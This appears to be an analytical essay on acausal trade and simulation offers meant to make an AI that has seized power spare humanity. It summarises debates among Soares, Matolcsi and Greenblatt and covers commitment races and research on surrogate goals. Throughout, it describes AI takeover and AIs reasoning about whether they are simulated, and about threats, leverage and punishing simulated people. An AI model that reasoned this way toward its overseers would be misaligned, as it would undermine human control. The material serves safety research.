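| Decision theory | What the AI wants | While unsure where it is | Once sure its world is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Real paperclips | Spares people if the chance of a simulation is above about 9% | Refuses |
| Evidential | Real paperclips | Spares people if its copies would together gain more than they lose | Refuses |
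| Updateless | Real paperclips | Spares people if the policy gains planets overall | Still spares them, but only if the simulators reward AIs that would |
| Causal or evidential | Its own survival | Spares people if the chance of a simulation is above about 0.4% | Refuses, for a very small gain |
| Causal or evidential | A high average reward across its copies | Spares people | Refuses |
| Updateless | A high average reward across its copies | Refuses if the simulators would not have simulated an AI known to refuse | Refuses |

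## Trade between worlds where alignment succeeds and worlds where it fails

An updateless AI can have a reason to spare people even if it is sure that nobody is simulating it. Some humans in worlds where people kept control of their AIs may be willing to make paperclips for an AI that would leave people alive. The simulation offer can therefore be seen as a form of acausal trade, in which people in worlds that went well give an AI what it wants in exchange for the survival of people in worlds that did not. Matolcsi thinks the two descriptions are of the same proposal. In a footnote to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he says that the proposal is just luckier people giving up resources to save unluckier ones, with no clever trick. Habryka would have left out the simulations because he thought ordinary acausal trade would work and the detailed scheme would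 not.

Each side of the trade has to predict what the other would do. In a world where humans win, they work out whether the AI that might have won instead would have spared the people in its power. If so, they give some planets to its goals. In a world where the AI wins, it predicts that humans elsewhere are doing this, so it leaves the Earth alone. Both sides gain because they value planets differently. An AI that wants paperclips doesn't care which world they are in. Humans who own most of a universe would hardly miss ten planets, but many of them would give up more than that to stop an AI in another world from killing everyone on Earth.

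### The price of one planet

The AI gains from the trade if

weight of successful worlds × payment > weight of failed worlds × cost of sparing people

Suppose that humans succeed in 10% of worlds and that sparing people loses the AI one planet. Sparing them then benefits the AI on average if 0.1 × reward > 0.9 × 1, so the AI breaks even at a reward of nine planets for each planet spared. With Matolcsi's figure of ten, a policy of sparing people gains the AI an average of one planet per world and loses it 0.9. The commenter avturchin, who also guessed that humans had about a 10% chance, arrived at ten planets too.

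The AI must be offered more if sparing people slows it down. Matolcsi would be surprised if the delay were more than a year, and he puts the loss at one part in 100 million of the universe. If everyone now alive had an equal share of the universe, 80 people could cover that loss by giving up their whole shares, assuming half of all worlds succeed at alignment. If only 10% succeed, the AI must be offered nine times as much, which would take the whole shares of 720 people.

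### Seventy-five coincidences

Soares objects that a 10% chance of success doesn't mean that 10% of worlds succeed. Suppose a thousand students of similar ability are about to sit an exam and don't know whether it will be easy or impossibly hard. Each might reasonably say that she has a 50% chance of passing, but either nearly all of them will pass or nearly none will. If they agree beforehand that those who pass will give money to those who fail, the agreement is almost worthless, because when many students need the money, hardly anyone will be able to pay it.

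Soares thinks alignment may be like the exam. The facts of computer science may let a civilization bumble its way to success, or they may put success far beyond us. In either case, nearly all the quantum branches that start from the present would turn out the same way, even though someone who can't tell which case is true might say the chances are even. An AI takeover would be evidence that the problem was too hard for us, and in that case very few nearby branches contain survivors who could reward the AI.

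To show how few there might be, Soares supposes that success would have needed 75 lucky coincidences, each as likely as heads on a coin toss. The share of branches where all 75 happen is

(1/2)⁷⁵ = 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 1 in 3.8 × 10²²

For every successful branch there are then about 3.8 × 10²² failed ones. If each successful branch has 10²¹ stars and gives them all away, that comes to 10²¹ / (3.8 × 10²²), or about a fortieth of a star, for each failed branch. The exact threshold depends on how many stars are within reach.

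The table shows how much more successful worlds must offer as success becomes rarer. The last column uses Matolcsi's estimate of how much the AI would lose from a year's delay.

| Share of branches that succeed | Planets per planet spared | Share of a universe needed to offset a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 part in 100 million |
| 10% | 9 | 1 part in 11 million |
| 1% | 99 | 1 part in a million |
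| 1 in a million | about a million | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | about a billion | 10 universes |
| 2⁻⁷⁵ | about 4 × 10²², more than there are | far more than there is |

A civilization that succeeded at alignment could easily give an AI a billion planets, so a deal would be possible even if alignment succeeded in only one world in a billion, as long as the AI gave up only the Earth. If the AI also had to accept a year's delay, the trade would fail even at a much higher success rate.

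### Who counts as the same people

Matolcsi was puzzled by the number, partly because Soares had written of branches that split off at the "last minute". He took this to mean the last sixty seconds, when the outcome would be almost settled. But people also care about versions of themselves that split off much earlier. He pointed out that in most branches that start today, somebody will have his memories and his ID card two years from now and will want to save the other versions of him. Only the ratio of failed to surviving branches matters, because although there might be many failed branches to save, there would also be many survivors to save them.

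Greenblatt suggested going back 35 years. Many people over 50 would exist on both sides of the split, and would care about the other versions of themselves and their children. He guessed they would care at least a tenth as much as they would about a version that had just split off.

The further back two branches split, the more chances there are for history to go differently. Matolcsi thought even five years allowed a lot of variation. In one branch, somebody might drop a nuclear bomb on Taiwan and halt the development of computer chips, while El Salvador's president legalized experiments on designer babies and they worked. Soares agreed that 75 coincidences going back 50 years would very likely be enough to save us, because quantum events affect who is born. But survivors whose branch split from ours so long ago would have many more doomed populations to choose from, and might prefer to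 help those closest to their own. He also doubted that people would accept such distant versions as themselves. A friend of his once lost a treat on a quantum coin toss and was sad that a different person would get to eat it.

### Would safety work be pointless?

Matolcsi and Greenblatt also argued that Soares couldn't believe in a number as small as 2⁻⁷⁵ and still think his work on AI safety worthwhile. Quantum events helped determine that Soares was born, rather than a less gifted sibling. If all the quantum events of the past 50 years could change the chance of success by no more than 2⁻⁷⁵, then his whole career could make no more difference than that, and he would do more good by buying bed nets to protect people from malaria.

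Greenblatt supposed that the risk of takeover would be one in 10 billion higher if Soares had never existed. Soares's existence depends on roughly one quantum coin toss, so a single toss can change the risk by trillions of times more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Over the past ten years, perhaps ten such tosses could have spared him an illness and given him another week of work. In a 20-year career, that week would reduce the risk by about one in 10 trillion, which is still billions of times more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Greenblatt admitted that the argument was messy, and that a success rate of one in 10 billion would be "rough from a trade perspective".

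Another commenter, mattmacdermott, replied that safety work could be worth doing for the same reason as voting, even if one person's effort makes no difference. Matolcsi had already answered a version of this argument, saying that if Soares works on safety because his choice is linked to the choices of similar people in worlds that can still be saved, then his decision to reward AIs should be linked to theirs in the same way.

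Soares mainly replied that he doesn't know which kind of world he is in. He asked whether Matolcsi would give up in a fully deterministic universe, where the outcome was fixed but unknown. Soares works for the sake of the worlds where his choices matter. He also said that 2⁻⁷⁵ was the point at which survivors could no longer buy a star, not his estimate of humanity's chances, and that he had meant it to apply most clearly to people who had already heard the AI's factories coming. If Earth is doomed, his best guess is that success would now take more than 75 coincidences, but he hadn't thought about it much and was open to argument.

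Soares is not being inconsistent, because Greenblatt's calculation averages over worlds where safety work can succeed and worlds where it can't, while Soares's small number applies only to the second kind. But an AI that has just won may not know which kind of world it is in either. Suppose it thinks there is a 99% chance that success is practically impossible everywhere and a 1% chance that humans succeed in half of all branches. The expected weight of successful branches is then 0.5%, and the AI would need 199 planets in return to break even, which a successful civilization could easily provide. The AI would need more than such a civilization could provide only if it were almost certain that humans never had a chance and based its decision on that certainty.

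### Guessing which AI to pay

The survivors also have to decide whose goals to serve. Soares pointed out that if humans fail in 99% of branches, those branches are split among AIs with different goals. One might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. The survivors would not know which AI had killed people elsewhere, so they would have to divide the resources they offer among many possible AIs.

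Matolcsi thinks the division makes no difference if the survivors correctly estimate how common each goal is. Suppose there are 100 equally common goals and humans succeed in 10% of worlds. Paperclip AIs then win 0.9% of all worlds and give up one planet in each. If survivors pick a goal to reward at random, they reward paperclip AIs in 0.1% of all worlds. To break even, the AIs need 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 planets in each of those worlds, as before. If the survivors thought paperclip AIs were half as common as they are, those AIs would need 18 planets to break even.

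A commenter, quetzal_rainbow, objected that there might be far too many possible AI goals to simulate. If it took 100 bits to describe an AI's goals, the survivors would need more than 10³⁰ simulations to cover every possibility, and they have far fewer planets than that. Matolcsi replied that no single civilization has to cover them all. Each can use a quantum event to choose one AI at random, so that together the successful branches trade with every AI in proportion to how common it is. Greenblatt thought the trade could also work without any other branches, if the AI was roughly updateless and had reasonable beliefs before it learned its own situation.

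Soares then extended the objection from goals to whole civilizations. He compared the survivors to someone who knows that a gas started compressed in one corner of a box and who measures its pressure and temperature long after it has spread out. That person could easily describe a plausible arrangement of the particles, but almost certainly not the real one. Similarly, survivors could imagine plausible dead civilizations far more easily than identify real ones, and most of what they offered would go to AIs that never existed. Each bit of this excess uncertainty doubles the amount they must offer. If one branch in a billion survived and the survivors' guesses were 50 bits too vague, that amount would rise by a factor of about 2⁸⁰, and offering a whole universe would not be enough to obtain a star. Soares thought even a mature superintelligence's guesses might be 1,000 bits too vague.

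Matolcsi answered with an example without other branches. One AI is in base reality and another is in a simulation run by aliens. One wants paperclips and the other corkscrews, and their worlds look quite different. Both know that one of them is simulated, and that the simulated one will receive ten real planets if it gives up one. Neither can tell which it is, so each should give up a planet. The aliens therefore influence the real AI without knowing what it wants or what its world is like.

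### The bet that Soares and Matolcsi never made

Neither man could persuade the other, so Matolcsi offered a $100 bet, to be decided by judges they both trusted. Soares agreed to bet $100 that he could convince at least two of three judges. Soares changed his mind while they were still working out the terms in private.

Soares called part of his earlier argument "straightforwardly incorrect". He reported in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that Matolcsi had convinced him survivors didn't need to identify the right dead civilizations, because they could look for living ones about to lose control of an AI. Even if the survivors invented the civilizations they simulated and guessed badly, an AI that couldn't tell an invented world from a real one should still accept the offer, as long as the simulated AIs didn't differ from real ones in a way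 it could predict. AIs that accept such offers together control more of reality than AIs that refuse.

Soares still thought the arrangement amounted to an AI selling humans to aliens, and he didn't concede that people should expect to be saved. A civilization that met a victorious AI could openly buy the people for one star and then give the AI a second. It wouldn't need to hide and test the AI before rewarding it with two stars for giving up one. An AI that expected such buyers would keep copies of its makers to sell. Some buyers might be honouring a bargain, and Soares now accepted that their share was "not vanishingly small". But others might buy people on a whim, and he expected whatever future we got to be weird rather than nice.

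Matolcsi still wanted survivors to run invented simulations as well as rescue real aliens. An AI might eventually discover that no friendly aliens were within its reach, and would then need another reason to have been careful. He thought the private discussion had been much more productive than the public one because both participants had to write down claims that a judge could assess.

### Insurance between civilizations

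If nearly all versions of humanity fail, other civilizations might provide the resources to save them. Greenblatt proposed a kind of mutual insurance among civilizations that don't yet know how competent they are. Each would promise that, if it kept control of its AIs, it would spend at least a thousandth of its resources on saving members that didn't. The promise would cover only civilizations that would have done the same if they had kept control.

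In Greenblatt's example, the civilization on each planet currently thinks it has a 50% chance of AI takeover, but by thinking harder it could learn that the chance is either almost 0 or almost 100%. These civilizations would all prefer to make the agreement before finding out. Afterwards, the safe ones would have nothing to gain from it.

Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumour in his throat. Nobody will share a cancer insurance pool with him, though some may give him charity. Greenblatt answered that the man should have joined the pool at ten, before he started smoking. He compared this to the version of *Counterfactual Mugging* that depends on a digit of pi, where he thinks an updateless agent pays even if it could have looked up the digit first.

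But Soares denies that good decision theory depends on promises made in ignorance. He expects a competent civilization to consider how its own history might have gone wrong and to reward whoever could have rescued it. A civilization that was bound to fail can't rescue anyone, so it has nothing to offer in return.

Soares's other main objection is that failures are correlated. If each of 1,000 civilizations had an independent 15% chance of success, about 150 would succeed, and each would have to save five or six others. If they all shared the same fate, there would be an 85% chance that all of them failed, leaving none to save the others, and a 15% chance that none needed saving. He thinks much of the danger comes from worlds where alignment is too hard for any civilization like ours. A more capable civilization might solve it, but would have little reason to pool its risk with civilizations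 that had no hope of doing so. The few members that did succeed would have to give up a great deal to save the rest.

Greenblatt accepted that the failures were probably highly correlated, but not that they would be nearly universal. Even in the worst tenth of cases, he expected more than one in 1,000 of these civilizations to keep control. At one in 1,000, each survivor would have to save 999 others. If every rescue had to make up for a year's delay, saving all 999 would take about one part in 100,000 of the survivor's resources, well below the thousandth it had promised. If survivors spent the full thousandth, the pool could cover everyone as long as more than about one member in 100,000 survived.

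Greenblatt also made a rough estimate that counted charity as well as insurance. If evolved life controls 1% of all resources and uses a millionth of that to save other species, that is one part in 100 million of the total. By Matolcsi's figure, this would be just about enough to make up for a year's delay. Both of Greenblatt's numbers are guesses, and if either were ten times too high, the amount would be too small.

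James Faville, another commenter, noted that people alive today can't join such a pool because they can't yet make their decisions depend on what aliens would do. An aligned AI would have to join for them, in worlds where they managed to build one. Matolcsi still thinks that deciding now to contribute is evidence that other civilizations will decide the same, so our own choice is part of what saves us. Soares compared this to a child who sees a firefighter rescue someone and says he would do the same if he were big and strong, but who deserves almost none of the credit. Matolcsi accepted the comparison for distant aliens, but not for survivors who are genetic copies of people alive today and whose decisions would be closely linked to ours.

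Even willing insurers might not offer the AI anything to leave people alone. Soares suggested that they could instead run copies of the dead in their own simulations, which might be no harder than working out what to offer the AI. If the AI knew that humanity was insured, it could also toss quantum coins and let people live in only a tiny fraction of its branches. By the end of the discussion, Greenblatt agreed that kindness was more likely than insurance to save people. His "wild guess" was that insurance had a 35% chance of making a difference, or 20% if Soares was right about how likely humanity was to fail.

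### What trade can add to success

Habryka called the returns from trade a "potential multiplier on our success". Anything humans offer to AIs in failed worlds has to come from worlds where humans kept control. If the share of successful worlds rises from 10% to 20%, humans have to give up four planets instead of nine to save one, and if no worlds succeed, they have nothing to offer. Habryka concluded that people should keep trying to get as much control over the future as they can, and that working out the details of these trades was not urgent. Matolcsi largely agreed. Greenblatt raised one exception, that more competent aliens might save some humans even if species like ours always failed, but he thought this was even worse to depend on.

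The possibility of trade could still change which dangers people worry about most. Greenblatt thinks these arguments should make people with ordinary moral views, who care mainly about those now alive, worry somewhat less about AI takeover. They might then give more attention to a danger like an engineered pandemic, which leaves no victorious AI to bargain with. Habryka thinks the deaths of billions would be far less bad than the loss of humanity's whole future. An AI that spared the Earth and kept everything else would still have taken nearly all of that future, so the possibility of trade gives him little reason to worry less about takeover.

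## Where an offer becomes a threat

An AI that refuses threats on principle might still accept a trade, so the simulators' plan could fail if the AI saw it as a threat. An offer is a plan to leave someone better off than some baseline if they comply, while a threat is a plan to leave them worse off than that baseline if they don't. The baseline is usually what would have happened if the person making the proposal had stayed away. A baker who sells you bread makes an offer, because without her you would have your money but no bread. A mugger who says he will kill you unless you hand over your money makes a threat, because without him you would keep your money and not be in danger.

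Choosing a baseline is harder when someone may have a duty to help. Suppose a sailor finds a drowning man and will pull him out only for $10,000. If the sailor had stayed home, the man would have drowned, so by that baseline this is an offer. But if sailors have a duty to rescue people, the sailor is threatening to withhold help he owes.

### Three baselines for a simulated AI

The simulated AI would not exist if the simulators had run no simulation, and it would have carried on undisturbed if they had run one without conditions. They may also owe the AI something because they created it. The table classifies three plans for an AI that refuses to spare people against each of these baselines.

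| What happens to an AI that refuses | Baseline: no simulation | Baseline: a simulation without conditions | Baseline: what the simulators owe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paperclip AI gets a server instead of ten planets | Offer | Offer | Offer, unless they owed it planets |
| An AI that wants to survive gets shut down | Offer, if a short life is better than none | Threat | Threat, if they owed it continued existence |
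| An AI suffers | Threat | Threat | Threat |

The paperclip AI values only real paperclips, so it loses nothing if it refuses and ends up on a server. The plan would be a threat only if the simulators already owed the AI planets, and it is hard to see why they would owe planets to an AI that had just seized power. Making an AI suffer is a threat by any of the three baselines. People can reasonably disagree only about the shutdown.

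To decide whether a proposal is a threat, the philosopher David Gauthier considers the person making it as well as the person receiving it. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he counts a conditional plan as a threat only if carrying it out would be inappropriate for the person who made it, on prudential, moral or legal grounds. He concentrates on prudential grounds, where carrying out the plan would leave that person worse off. A farmer who says "if you don't help with my harvest, I won't help with yours" is not making a threat, because he has no reason to help a neighbour who didn't help him.

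In another of Gauthier's examples, two farmers maintain a shared lane to the public road. The first plans to stop helping, since the second needs the lane and would maintain it alone. The second replies that he would then let it fall into ruin. This is a threat, because he would rather do all the work than have no lane.

Simulators who promise an AI ten planets are not making a threat by the prudential test, because they give something up only if the AI complies. Promising to make the AI suffer if it refuses is a threat, because causing the suffering would use computing power and gain the simulators nothing. Shutting down the AI saves computing power, so it is not a threat by that test. It could still be one on moral grounds if the simulators had a duty to keep the AI alive.

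### Why an agent might ignore threats

Gauthier argues that a rational person can sincerely promise to return a favour but usually can't sincerely make a threat. If the neighbour helps with the harvest and the farmer repays him, the farmer is still better off than if he had promised nothing. But carrying out the threat about the lane after it fails would leave the farmer worse off than if he had never made it. He can foresee this, so he can't intend to carry it out. Gauthier notes that Daniel Klein drew the same contrast when formalizing the economist Thomas Schelling's work on commitment.

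Gauthier allows an exception for a general policy of making threats. A firm that always retaliates when competitors cut prices might gain more from the policy than it loses when a threat fails. But he rules out "apocalyptic" threats, which, if carried out, would harm the threatener more than the whole policy could make up for. He also suggests that threats might never be rational in a world of fully rational people, because the best response to a threatener may be a policy of resisting.

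In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguishes having such a policy from acting on it. He imagines a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees that threats can no longer influence the man, so he has no reason to carry them out. Parfit thinks taking the drug is rational, but that the crazy things the man does afterwards are still irrational.

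In Parfit's other example, two people are stranded on an island, and one has a bomb and tries to enslave the other with threats. The victim trains himself to ignore threats, and the bomber knows it. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the victim hands over a coconut. Parfit thinks it could be rational to become someone who ignores threats, but not to die for a coconut. An updateless reasoner might ignore even this threat if ignoring threats had looked like the best policy beforehand. This is much the same disagreement as the one about MacAskill's box with the bomb in it.

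Nobody has a reason to threaten an AI that is known to ignore threats, but an AI that ignored every conditional proposal would miss good trades. For example, a paperclip AI with a 50% chance of being in a simulation whose creators would reward it would miss out on four and a half planets on average if it mistook Matolcsi's offer for a threat.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Even a genuine offer can be unfair. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide $10 with a responder, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. A responder who is known to accept anything will get offers of $1. One who refuses anything below $5 gives proposers a reason to be fair, but gets nothing whenever a proposer honestly believes a lower offer is fair.

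Yudkowsky described a policy that does better. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair and the proposer offers $4, keeping $6. The responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then averages slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, so they gain nothing by offering less than a fair split. The responder averages about $3.33, compared with nothing if they always refuse. In general, when the offer is x dollars and x is less than 5, the responder must accept with a probability slightly below 5 / (10 − x).

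| Offer | Accept slightly less often than | Responder's average, about | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | always accept | $5.00 | $5 |
| $4 | 83% | $3.33 | just under $5 |
| $3 | 71% | $2.14 | just under $5 |
| $2 | 63% | $1.25 | just under $5 |
| $1 | 56% | $0.56 | just under $5 |

The same method works for threats when the victim knows what the threatener stands to gain. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose a crash is worth −100 to each driver, winning 5, losing −1, and both swerving 0. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves gives each driver an average of 2. If one driver commits to going straight, the other can swerve 97% of the time. The committed driver then averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, less than the coin toss would give him. The other driver averages about −4, far better than the −100 he would get by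 never swerving. If the other driver didn't know what the committed driver stood to gain, he could avoid rewarding the threat only by refusing to give in.

An AI with this policy might refuse a simulation offer that would benefit it. Suppose that worlds where humans win and worlds where the AI wins have equal weight. The AI loses one planet by sparing the Earth, and humans would give up to 100 planets for it. The trade gains them 99 planets in total, so an AI that considers an equal split fair would expect to receive 50.5. If humans offer ten, they gain 90 and the AI gains nine, and the AI would accept with a probability just under 49.5 / 90, or 55%. Matolcsi's tariff is well above what a paperclip AI needs to break even, but an AI might still think it unfair.

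### Soares's charge and the 25% rule

Soares considered a plan aimed at an AI that cares only about its own sensory reward. In the few worlds where humans survived, they would run a huge number of copies of the AI and give each a low reward if it betrayed people. Soares says this is technically a threat, because humans would be committing to hurt the AI to change what it does, even though doing so would leave them worse off.

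He expects an AI with a logical decision theory to ignore the threat, so that people who see that threatening it is pointless never run the copies. Humans could influence the AI only if they would punish the copies even after learning that this would achieve nothing.

Some people might be stubborn enough to do that. Soares thinks the AI still wouldn't give in, because if it did, other agents would have a reason to make themselves just as stubborn and hide that they had done it on purpose.

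Matolcsi agrees that a smart AI might refuse to give in to such threats, but his main objection to them is moral. His own scheme is meant to leave every simulated AI better off for having existed, so an AI that wants only to survive keeps up to a 25% chance of surviving even if it refuses.

Whether the 25% rule meets Matolcsi's own test depends on how the AI feels about being shut down. Suppose that, compared with never having existed, survival is better for the AI by an amount V and a short life ending in shutdown is worse by an amount D. A 25% chance of survival leaves it better off on average if 0.25 × V > 0.75 × D, meaning D is less than a third of V. The rule easily meets the test for an AI that merely likes being alive, but not for one that dreads shutdown as much as it values survival. Matolcsi also set 25% as a maximum, so the simulators would need to set a minimum as well to be sure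 of meeting the test.

The rule fails Soares's test for an AI that cares about the average fate of its copies, because running the simulations lowers that average even if every copy spares people but keeps power. Raising the 25% wouldn't solve the problem, because the average stays below 100% unless every AI that refuses survives. If they all survive, the simulators can't use survival as a reward.

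An AI that adds up its surviving copies instead of averaging them would see the same rule as a gift. If one real copy and nine simulated copies all refuse, it can expect 3.25 survivors instead of one.

But if the baseline is a simulation without conditions, the 25% rule is a threat to either AI, because the simulators could keep an AI running on a small server with few resources but shut it down to influence others like it. Whether the rule is a threat matters only if the AI refuses to give in to threats. A causal reasoner that wants to survive considers only its chances of survival, so it may give in whether the plan is called an offer or a threat.

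### The dangers of punishing

Punishment may tempt simulators because it needs far fewer resources than a reward of ten planets. But if the AI ignores the threat, they must either break their word or cause suffering that helps nobody. If they have promised to run a million simulations, keeping their word would mean inflicting the punishment a million times.

An AI might also have committed to resisting threats before it receives one. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that agents who consider only the consequences of their actions have a reason to commit themselves as early as possible. He calls such agents bullies, because they make threats whenever they expect them to work, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats from others. In a game of Chicken, the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins if the other driver sees it happen, but they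 crash if both do it at once.

In a race to commit first, an agent loses if it learns about the other's commitment before making its own, whichever commitment comes earlier in time. An AI that reads a human promise and then decides what to do is moving second, even if the humans won't carry out the promise for a million years. This gives the AI a reason to adopt a policy on threats before it thinks much about who might threaten it, and so before it knows enough to choose well.

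In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying by different theories of fair division. They have 100 stars to divide, and one of them can't use more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives each AI 50 stars. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so the AI that can use all 100 gets about 67 and the other about 33. If the first insists on 67 and the second treats any demand above 50 as bullying, their commitments lead to war even though both are trying to be fair.

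Kokotajlo argues that threats and costly fights could be a serious danger among AIs even if they are rare among humans. An AI could make a commitment more binding than any human could by changing its code, and some AIs may be hard to retaliate against and have little reputation to lose. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she could have committed to it. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

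*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that a superintelligence could resist this kind of influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the method might stop a small conflict between two commitments from becoming a disaster, which is a much weaker claim.

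An AI that punishes those who threaten it would have people to punish in the worlds where it has won, because the people whose descendants might have threatened it would be in its power. It could hurt them to discourage others from making similar threats. An offer of a reward, such as ten planets, would not give it this reason to hurt them.

An AI might use the same method against humans. If simulators hurt copies of an AI to make it spare people, a victorious AI elsewhere could hurt simulated people to make a successful civilization hand over planets. That civilization would want to ignore such a threat, so it has little reason to expect its own threats to work on an AI that thinks the same way. When a commenter warned Matolcsi that acausal trade could be very frightening, he agreed not to commit unconditionally to his scheme while people don't know how to deal with blackmail.

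### Roko's basilisk

The best-known version of this threat is aimed at humans. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped create it. It could punish them even after they had died, by simulating them. People who foresaw the punishment would have a reason to help. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills anyone who looks at it.

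The usual reasons for rejecting the threat that a future superintelligence will punish people who didn't help create it are strong. Once the superintelligence exists, punishing people can't make it exist any sooner, so doing so would waste resources. It might still punish people to follow a policy it would have chosen earlier, but that policy is useful only if people respond to it, and people who ignore such threats give the AI no reason to adopt the policy. Acausal trade also requires people to predict a superintelligence in enough detail for its policy to depend on their response, which they can't do. They can just as easily imagine another AI that punishes anyone who *did* help.

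### Making a carried-out threat harmless

Refusing threats does not protect a victim from a threatener who misjudges them, as in Parfit's coconut story. A surrogate goal can limit the damage. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's history of the idea, *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later.

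*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a surrogate goal with a business dispute. Alice tells Bob's AI agent that unless Bob leaves the local market, she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking him. Bob tells his agent to treat a threat to burn $100 as seriously as a threat to spend it on those advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. Her threat is as likely to work as before, but if it fails and she carries it out, Bob loses nothing.

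Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $200, the advertisements would cost him $1,000, and his agent gives in 70% of the time. If Alice always carries out her threat when the agent refuses, Bob's average loss is 0.7 × $200 + 0.3 × $1,000 = $440. With the surrogate goal, the threats she carries out cost him nothing, so his average loss is 0.7 × $200 = $140. Alice loses nothing from the change, so she has no reason to punish Bob for making it.

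A successful human civilization could give its own AI a surrogate goal in case other civilizations threatened it. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggests a strong wish that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across should exist. Such spheres almost never occur naturally, so the goal would rarely interfere with the AI's other activities. A distant power that wanted to coerce the AI could threaten to make one of these spheres instead of threatening to hurt simulated people.

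The threatener has to believe that the AI really cares about the sphere. Baumann points out that after adopting the goal, the AI has a reason to hide it, because people who know about it can use it in threats. A threatener able to simulate the AI accurately could check whether it has the goal. The goal must also leave threats about as attractive as before. If it makes them less attractive, threateners may punish the AI for adopting it, and they would do so by targeting something the AI already cared about. If it makes them more attractive, there will be more threats.

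This balance is difficult to get right because threateners know things their victims don't. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener who alone knows how much it would lose by carrying out each threat, for example through damage to its reputation. If burning $100 is slightly worse for Alice than running the advertisements, perhaps because she enjoys attacking Bob, she will still threaten to run the advertisements. Bob could persuade her to switch by having his agent give in more often to threats to burn money, but that would make threatening him more profitable.

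Another objection, from Yudkowsky, is that an AI that has come to care about the sphere might want to protect that goal in turn, by adopting another surrogate or removing the first. Baumann thinks the AI could commit not to change its goals again. He adds that an updateless AI avoids the problem, since it can take threats about the sphere seriously just because that is the best policy for its original goals.

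Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models the goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. A simple prompt did much worse than fine-tuning or a three-step method. In the three-step method, the model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model translates it into the ordinary threat, then responds to the translation in a fresh context. The final step leaves out the original message because a model that knew the threat was harmless might be less willing to give in.

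Fine-tuning and the three-step method worked about equally well on the threats, but the three-step method had fewer side effects on the model's other behaviour. All the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, which was an old model by the time the results appeared. The experiments tested only how the agents responded, so they don't show whether a threatener would trust the agent enough to change its threat.

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, an idea that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines a safe one as a change to the players' strategies that leaves all of them at least as well off as they would otherwise have been, whatever strategies they started with. Nobody therefore has to predict how the bargaining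 would have gone.

This standard is hard to meet. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) compares a game of Chicken with a game in which Alice and Bob receive $5 each. Which is better for them depends on how they would have played Chicken, so replacing one with the other may not be safe. Making crashes harmless would be safe if the drivers kept playing exactly as before, but they would probably swerve less if they knew that crashes were harmless. The proofs therefore need an assumption about behaviour. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), for example, assumes that people play two games in corresponding ways when the games have the same structure and neither contains an obviously bad move.

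*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* also describes "renegotiation", in which two programs compute what they would have done by default and, if the result is wasteful, switch to something better for both. Kokotajlo's two AIs could use this to replace their war with a division of the stars that both prefer. Both must already have adopted compatible programs, which may be hard for civilizations that never meet.

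When a threat succeeds, the victim still loses what it hands over. Bob's agent gives up the market 70% of the time, and a civilization whose AI cares about preventing platinum spheres could lose planets to anyone who credibly threatened to make one.

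## Would a later civilization keep the promise?

An AI that would accept a genuine offer still has to believe that somebody will keep the promise. The people who promise it planets today are afraid that an AI will kill them and everyone they know, but the people who would have to hand over the planets will be safe and will gain nothing by doing it. If the reward is deferred, the AI will already have done its honest work and can't take it back. With a simulation offer, the people who owe the reward live in a world where humans kept control, and the people they would save live in other worlds that they will never see.

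Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when people make it but no longer best when they have to carry it out. According to *Time Consistency*, a post on the economics blog Money and Banking, the test is whether a future policymaker will have both the means and the motivation to break the commitment. A civilization that owns many galaxies and fears nobody would have both when the time came to reward the AI systems.

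### The traveller in the desert

The standard illustration is a problem named after Derek Parfit. In LessWrong's version, *Parfit’s Hitchhiker*, you are dying of thirst in the desert when a driver stops. You are both completely selfish, and he reads faces so well that you can't lie to him. He offers to take you to town if you will give him $100 from a cash machine when you arrive. You want to agree, but you know that once you are in town you will have no reason to pay. He sees this in your face and drives off.

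The driver's decision to rescue the traveller depends on what the traveller would do in town. A traveller who follows functional decision theory survives because they would pay at the cash machine, even though the driver can no longer leave them behind by then. A causal reasoner would not pay at that point, so the driver leaves them in the desert, where they die.

With a deferred reward, humanity is the traveller, the AI is the driver, and the town is a future in which humans are in charge. The driver can look at the person who will decide whether to pay him. The AI has a harder task, because it has to predict what people who may not exist yet will do, from what it knows about the people who made the promise.

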